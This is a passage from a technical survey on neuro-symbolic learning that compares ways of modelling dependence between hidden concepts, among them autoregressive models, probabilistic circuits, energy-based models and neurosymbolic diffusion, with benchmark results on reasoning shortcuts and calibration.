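| Softmax over concept vectors | 1,048,576 | total of the admissible entries |
| Autoregressive | 20 per concept vector, one after another | no efficient exact method |
| Circuit, as a mixture of M factorised models | 21 · M | one pass through a larger circuit |
| Pairwise energy model | 210 | ratio of two sums over concept vectors |
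| Masked diffusion | 20 per step, up to 20 steps | estimate from samples |

### Softmax and autoregressive models

A softmax over concept vectors can represent any distribution, and the label's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the concept vectors consistent with it. However, the softmax needs one output per concept vector, which makes it impractical for all but small problems. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA would need about 2.1 million outputs, and a 30 × 30 map in which each cell has one of five costs would need 5⁹⁰⁰, a number with 630 digits.

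An autoregressive model avoids this by predicting the concepts one after another. With a flexible enough network, it can represent any distribution, and computing the probability of one vector takes only k predictions. Summing over many vectors is harder. Suppose the label means that exactly 10 of 20 concepts are on. For a factorised model, one can go through the concepts in order and track only how many are on so far, which takes about 200 numbers. In an autoregressive model, the next prediction depends on which concepts are on, so histories with the same count can't be combined, and the sum runs over 184,756 separate vectors.

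Even the probability of a single concept is #P-hard to compute in general, because it requires summing over all the earlier ones. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, therefore approximate the sum around one vector sampled from the model. For each position, they try every value while holding the other positions fixed, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This gives each concept a distribution given all the others. They then treat these distributions as independent and pass them through a compiled circuit, as for a factorised model. For a Sudoku grid with 81 cells and nine digits, the model must evaluate 729 grids per sample.

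The independence assumption thus returns, but only in the neighbourhood of each sample. Suppose a model of the traffic light gives probability 1/2 each to "only red" and "only green", a distribution that no factorised model can represent. Around the sample "only red", the red lamp must be on given that the green one is off, and the green lamp must be off given that the red one is on. The local approximation therefore puts all its probability on the sample, and the loss is zero. If the model is instead uniform over the three allowed states, then around the sample "neither" each lamp has probability 1/2 of being on given that the other is off, and the product gives the forbidden state a probability of 1/4. The loss is 0.09, although the model itself gives that state probability zero.

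The approximation also covers little of what a large model can produce. For the language model GPT-2, Ahmed and colleagues measured an entropy of 81 bits for the model itself and 35 bits for the approximation around a sample.

They tested the loss on Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries and on maps from the game Warcraft II, where the network must output the minimum-weight path between two corners of a 12 × 12 grid. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for the maps, the percentage of outputs that form any valid path.

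| Model | Sudoku, correct | Map, correct path | Map, valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 16.8 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Factorised, semantic loss | 22.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Autoregressive | 22.4 | 62.0 | 76.6 |
| Autoregressive, pseudo-semantic loss | 28.2 | 66.0 | 79.0 |

On the maps, both kinds of model use the same image network, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of dependence. Predicting the path edge by edge raised the share of valid paths by about 20 percentage points, and the loss added 2 more. Dependence probably helps here because a map can have several minimum-weight paths, and a factorised network that is unsure between two of them may combine edges from both. A Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so there is no uncertainty between solutions to represent. The Sudoku models also differ in architecture, since one is convolutional and the other recurrent.

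In both tasks the training data contain the full answer, so none of these outputs is a hidden concept. The results show that an autoregressive model produces more coherent outputs when it has labels for them, but not how it would divide probability among concept vectors consistent with the same labels.

### Circuits and semantic probabilistic layers

A probabilistic circuit builds a joint distribution from distributions over single concepts. Product units multiply distributions over different concepts, and sum units take weighted averages of distributions over the same concepts. A sum unit works like a hidden choice between alternatives, which lets the circuit represent dependence between concepts.

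A mixture of factorised models is a circuit with one sum at the top. Placing sums lower down can make the model much smaller. For example, a flat mixture needs 100 components to cover all pairs of two-digit numbers that add up to 99. In each pair, the units digits must add up to 9, because two digits cannot add up to 19, so the tens digits must also add up to 9. A circuit can therefore multiply a mixture over the ten possible pairs of units digits by a mixture over the ten possible pairs of tens digits. This gives all 100 pairs of numbers positive probability with 20 components, but it treats the units and tens digits as independent of each other.

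Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, put a circuit of this kind at the end of a neural network. Their layer computes

p(c | x) = q(c | x) · [1 if c satisfies the constraint, otherwise 0] / Z(x)

where q is a probabilistic circuit whose weights come from the network, and Z(x) is the total probability that q gives to vectors that satisfy the constraint. A second circuit, compiled from the constraint, supplies the bracket. If both circuits split up the concepts in the same way, computing Z takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. A mixture of factorised models fits any constraint circuit, because a product over single concepts can be split in any way. In another version of the layer, the network sets the weights inside the constraint circuit itself, so one circuit is enough.

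Van Krieken and colleagues described these layers in 2024 as mixtures, whereas Song and Hoehndorf list them, with DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, among models that have a factorised concept distribution. The 2022 paper by Ahmed and colleagues shows that the first description is correct. In its path experiments, q was a mixture of 2, 4 or 8 factorised models, and the paper derives the semantic loss as the special case where q has a single component. Even in that case, the concepts are dependent once the layer has conditioned on the constraint.

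Song and Hoehndorf's description fits only the special case. In their experiments, they add a separate output with one probability per concept and compute the concept scores from it. Their results for "semantic probabilistic layers" are close to those of DeepProbLog, but they provide little evidence about the original mixture.

With the same image network and baseline scores as in the table above, the layer found the correct path for 78.2% of the Warcraft maps, and all of its paths were valid. It got slightly fewer individual edges right than the factorised network (96.3% against 97.7%), as one would expect, since choosing a different path gets many edges wrong at once. On a smaller path task, the layer was correct in 37.6% of cases, compared with 28.5% for the semantic loss. On a task of predicting how people rank types of sushi, the layer scored 20.8% and the semantic loss 15.0%.

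In these comparisons, the layer differs from the semantic loss in two ways. It can express dependence between concepts, and it removes every invalid answer at prediction time. A layer with a single component would separate the two effects, but the reported searches start at two components, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from dependence.

The experiments also don't involve hidden concepts, and the layer needs a change before it can handle them. If the constraint is "the concepts yield this label", conditioning on it leaves only admissible vectors, whatever the network has learned, so the label gives no training signal. The network can instead be trained on Z, which is then the label's probability. For a mixture, Z is the weighted average of the components' weighted model counts. This brings back the semantic loss, which does not depend on how the probability is divided among the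 admissible vectors.

Compilation limits scale. For the Warcraft maps, Ahmed and colleagues restricted the constraint to paths with fewer than 29 edges, a bound they took from the training set.

### Energy-based and pairwise models

An energy-based model gives each concept vector a score, the energy, and makes vectors with low energy more probable. In a pairwise model, the energy has one term per concept and one per pair of concepts:

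p(c | x) is proportional to exp(−E), with E = Σ aᵢ · cᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ · cᵢ · cⱼ

The pair terms create the dependence. For the traffic light in the glare, suppose each lamp adds −5 to the energy when it is on, and the pair adds 15 when both are on. "Only red" and "only green" then have energy −5, "neither" has 0 and "both" has 5, so the model gives "only red" and "only green" a probability of 49.8% each.

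The energies are not normalized, so the label's probability is a sum over the admissible vectors divided by a sum over all vectors. Both sums can be computed efficiently for special structures such as chains and trees, but are intractable in general. Ahmed and colleagues call this intractability the main drawback of energy-based models, and note that restricting the models to simple structures gives up both expressiveness and the ability to handle complex constraints.

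A pairwise model of twenty concepts needs only 210 numbers, but it cannot represent every distribution. In the version of XOR with three binary concepts and the label "even number of 1s", four vectors are admissible. For any choice of the terms a and b, the average energy of these four vectors equals the average energy of the other four, because each concept and each pair of concepts takes every combination of values equally often in both groups. A pairwise model therefore cannot drive the probability of every wrong vector to zero without also driving the probability of at least one admissible vector to zero.

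Marra and colleagues cite several systems of this family, including Markov logic and NeuPSL (Neural Probabilistic Soft Logic), as evidence that concepts need not be independent. NeuPSL gives each variable a degree of truth between 0 and 1, adds a penalty for each violated rule, and predicts the values with the lowest total penalty. It therefore has the same ambiguity as fuzzy logic: if two lamps each have the value one half, this can mean either that one is lit but it is uncertain which, or that both are half on.

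For training at scale, Marra and colleagues point to the *pseudo-likelihood*, which replaces the sum over all vectors with the probability of each variable given the observed values of the others. Researchers have used it for proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids, then used a separate solver to find the best sequence. This works because every amino acid is observed in the training data. Hidden concepts have no observed values to condition on, so a neuro-symbolic predictor would first have to guess them.

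### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, by van Krieken and colleagues, makes such a guess part of training. It adapts masked diffusion, a language-modelling technique in which a network learns to restore hidden words, so that the network learns to restore hidden concepts instead.

**Masking and unmasking.** The masking process takes a complete concept vector and hides each concept independently with probability t, where t ranges from 0 (all concepts visible) to 1 (all hidden). The network receives the image and the partly masked vector and predicts all the masked concepts at once, with a separate distribution for each, so its prediction at each step is factorised.

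The exact sampler starts with every concept masked. It picks a masked concept at random, draws its value from the network's prediction, and runs the network again with that value filled in, until no concept is masked. For example, suppose an XOR image pair has label 1 and the model gives equal probability to (0, 1) and (1, 0). With both digits masked, the network predicts 1 with probability one half for each digit. If the sampler draws a 0 for the first digit, the network then predicts 1 for the second digit with probability 1. Half of the samples are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0). The samples capture the dependence between the digits without a joint prediction because the network conditions each prediction on the values already drawn.

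The exact sampler needs one step per concept. For large problems, van Krieken and colleagues use fewer steps and unmask several concepts in each. Concepts drawn in the same step are independent, so using fewer steps makes the approximation cruder.

**The loss.** Once some concepts are visible, the distribution over the rest is a product. The label's probability given those visible concepts is then an ordinary weighted model count, and all the tools built for factorised models apply to it. This is the reason for choosing diffusion over an autoregressive model. The loss is an upper bound on minus the logarithm of the label's probability, and it has three terms:

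- The *concept term* is the error in restoring the masked concepts: (1/t) · Σ −log p(cᵢ | x, visible concepts), summed over the masked concepts.
- The *output term* is a semantic loss for each part of the label, such as each digit of a sum, computed from the factorised prediction given the visible concepts.
- The *entropy term* subtracts the entropy of the guessed concept vectors, so that guesses which cover many admissible vectors lower the loss.

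The first two terms are averages over random times and random masks.

The training data contain no concepts, so the model must sample the vectors that it then masks and restores, restricting them to those that yield the known label. A compiled circuit can enforce this restriction exactly. Otherwise, the sampler draws several candidates at each step and prefers those that get the most parts of the label right.

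Suppose the XOR model is split evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). When both digits are masked, its factorised prediction gives the label a probability of only 1/2. Both are masked one third of the time on average, so the output term is (log 2)/3, or 0.23. The concept term is log 2 and the entropy term subtracts log 2, so the total loss is 0.23. A model that is certain of (0, 1) scores zero on all three terms. With the weights from the derivation, the loss is therefore lower for the certain model here, although the model can represent the even split exactly.

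In practice, van Krieken and colleagues put adjustable weights on the concept and entropy terms and report that these weights were critical to performance. A larger entropy weight can make the even split the better solution.

They also approximate two of the terms. The output term still involves weighted model counts, so for large problems they sample complete concept vectors, count how many get each part of the label right, and estimate the gradient from those counts. Because each part is counted separately, a sample can be useful even when no sample gets the whole label right. The entropy of the guesses is too hard to compute exactly, so they use the entropy of the network's first prediction, when everything is masked. The *conditional* version first restricts this prediction to vectors that yield the label, which requires a circuit. The *unconditional* version skips the restriction.

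Computing the most probable label is also intractable, so the model samples concept vectors, applies the program to each, and predicts the label that occurs most often.

### Results on large reasoning problems

Van Krieken and colleagues ran every experiment with ten random seeds. On the addition of two 15-digit numbers, the diffusion model reached 77.3% accuracy. A-NeSI, which assumes independence and trains a second network to approximate the reasoning, reached 76.8%, and the best exact method reached 79.0%. The researchers had expected the diffusion model to have no real advantage, because the task has no shortcuts and the digits do not depend on each other.

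In the second task, the label is the lowest-cost path across a Warcraft map, and the hidden concepts are the costs of the cells, each of which takes one of five values. The program is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths. In the Warcraft experiments above, the network output the path directly. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

| Method | 12 × 12 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|
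| I-MLE, continuous costs | 97.2 | 93.7 |
| EXAL | 94.2 | 80.9 |
| A-NeSI | 94.6 | 17.1 |
| A-NeSI with reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 67.6 |
| Diffusion model | 99.4 | 97.4 |

The diffusion model has a considerable advantage on the large grid, but this is unlikely to come from representing uncertainty. The map shows the terrain, which determines the cost, so the correct concept distribution is deterministic and a factorised model can express it. The diffusion model also differs from EXAL and A-NeSI in its loss and in how it estimates gradients, and the comparison includes no factorised network trained in the same way. The method probably trains better, but it is unclear whether modelling dependence between concepts is the reason.

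### Results on tasks with shortcuts

RSBench includes MNIST-Half, MNIST-EvenOdd and BDD-OIA. The table compares the diffusion model with DeepProbLog alone and DeepProbLog with BEARS. All values are percentages, and "other sums" are digit combinations that do not occur in training.

| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | With BEARS | Diffusion, unconditional | Diffusion, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
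| Half: digit accuracy | 42.8 | 43.3 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
| Half: digit accuracy, other sums | 39.0 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Half: calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 4.6 |
| Half: calibration error, other sums | 86.7 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 11.2 |
| EvenOdd: digit accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20.3 |
| EvenOdd: digit accuracy, other sums | 7.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| EvenOdd: calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
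| EvenOdd: calibration error, other sums | 85.4 | 26.8 | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Driving: action F1 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 | – |
| Driving: concept F1 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 | – |
| Driving: calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 | – |

MNIST-EvenOdd is the clearest example of shortcut awareness. The even and the odd digits each have six valid readings, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over them should read about 17% of digits correctly. The conditional diffusion model read 20% correctly, and its calibration error was 2.6 points, so its confidence was about as low as its accuracy.

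On MNIST-Half, spreading probability evenly over the three valid readings would give an accuracy of about 62%. Both diffusion models did better, at 71% and 79%. Nothing in the training data favours the correct reading, so the extra accuracy must come from a bias in the network or the training procedure. This bias may not carry over to other tasks.

The two diffusion models have the same architecture and can express the same distributions. They differ only in their substitute for the entropy. On MNIST-Half, the calibration error is 37.9 points with the unconditional entropy and 4.6 with the conditional entropy. The unconditional version was more accurate on the training sums but no better calibrated than BEARS. This is the most direct evidence that expressiveness alone does not produce calibrated concepts. The unconditional entropy rewards the model for spreading probability over all vectors,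 including those that contradict the label, and the output term counteracts this spreading. The conditional entropy rewards uncertainty only where the label permits it. Similarly, the small autoregressive model on pairs of MNIST digits was overconfident on XOR with the semantic loss and much less so with the uniform target.

In the table, DeepProbLog's errors on MNIST-Half are as hard to reconcile with its digit accuracy as those in the original BEARS study. The conditional model also has the same error and spread across seeds, 11.17 ± 1.35, for the other sums of both digit tasks. This looks like a copying mistake, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

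On the driving scenes, the only real-world task of the three, BEARS did slightly better than the diffusion model on concepts and calibration, and slightly worse on actions. Plain DeepProbLog predicted the actions best. The conditional version has no result on this task. So on realistic images, a dependent distribution inside one network had no clear advantage over an ensemble of factorised networks, although both were far better calibrated than a single factorised network.

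The joint models are easier to scale than BEARS, which needs several networks and a compiled program. However, van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs either an efficient circuit or a label that splits into parts, and that a task with a single yes-or-no label and a very large program has neither.

### Latent concepts in an ontology

Work on ontologies gives some evidence on how the two remedies compare outside digit sums. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh et al., 2026) learns hidden concepts from rules in OWL 2 EL, a restricted ontology language that large medical and biological ontologies use because it permits fast reasoning. Moose compiles the ontology and a fixed list of individuals into a circuit once, before training. A classifier with shared weights then takes one individual at a time, such as an image, and outputs a probability for each hidden concept.

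The circuit receives a weight for every possible fact. An observed fact has weight 1 or 0, a hidden concept has the probability given by the classifier, and every other unobserved fact has weight 1/2. The weighted model count measures how well the predictions fit the ontology and the observations, and its gradient trains the classifier. The facts are weighted as if they were independent variables, so the basic model is factorised.

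OWL 2 EL has no "or", which is a source of ambiguity. One can state that nothing is both a cat and a dog, but not that every animal in the data is one of the two, so evidence against "cat" gives the classifier no reason to predict "dog". Mashkova and colleagues add the missing "one of these" rules from outside the language, for families of concepts that the user declares to be complete. They checked the main correctness proofs in Lean.

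The Moose experiments used MNIST digits with an ontology, under three kinds of supervision, and synthetic images of pizzas with an ontology written by experts. Moose outperformed the propositional, fuzzy-logic and embedding methods it was compared with. Further experiments used either a BEARS ensemble or a diffusion model in place of the factorised classifier. BEARS had the best accuracy, and the diffusion model had the best calibration. On the digit tasks of RSBench, the conditional diffusion model had been best on both measures. Which remedy gives more accurate concepts therefore depends on the task, but diffusion was better calibrated in both studies' digit experiments.

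### Soft priors with a factorised network

Prior knowledge can also remove wrong concept maps without a joint model. Song and Hoehndorf do this with the soft background rules described earlier. A concept vector that breaks a rule is down-weighted by a factor of exp(−β · λ), where λ is the rule's weight and β sets the overall strength of the rules.

They compared the method with others on four tasks, three of which appear in the table. The driving task uses six audited concepts from BDD-OIA. Each cell gives the concept F1 score (higher is better), then the calibration error (lower is better).

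| Method | Driving, six concepts | MNIST addition | MNIST-Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
| BEARS, three members | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.12 |
| Soft prior | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.18 | 0.40 / 0.26 |
| Full concept labels | 0.46 / 0.13 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.07 |

The soft prior gave the best concepts of any method without concept labels, and BEARS gave the best calibration. On the fourth task, a small logic puzzle, the prior made almost no difference (both it and DeepProbLog scored 0.78).

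Ablation tests link the gain to specific knowledge. In the addition data, the two digits always come in a fixed order that the sum does not determine, and one of the background rules specifies this order. Without that rule, the concept score fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and with no rules it was 0.22. The rule is needed only because the network can assign the two digits to the wrong positions. A per-object encoder with shared weights has a single valid concept map on this task, so it would have supplied the same information without the rule.

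Much of the benefit also depends on using the rules to predict the concepts. When Song and Hoehndorf used the rules and the predicted label to choose the most probable concept vector, the average score on addition was 0.92, and nine out of ten runs came close to the correct concepts. The network alone scored 0.50, so someone who reused the digit classifier in another program would get the weaker predictions.

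The method depends on the quality of its rules. Its concept score declined gradually when the researchers deleted rules at random. When they added a wrong rule that favoured a shortcut, the answers moved toward the shortcut, and giving that rule more weight moved them further.

On the driving task, the soft prior had the highest concept score among the methods without concept labels and also the highest calibration error.
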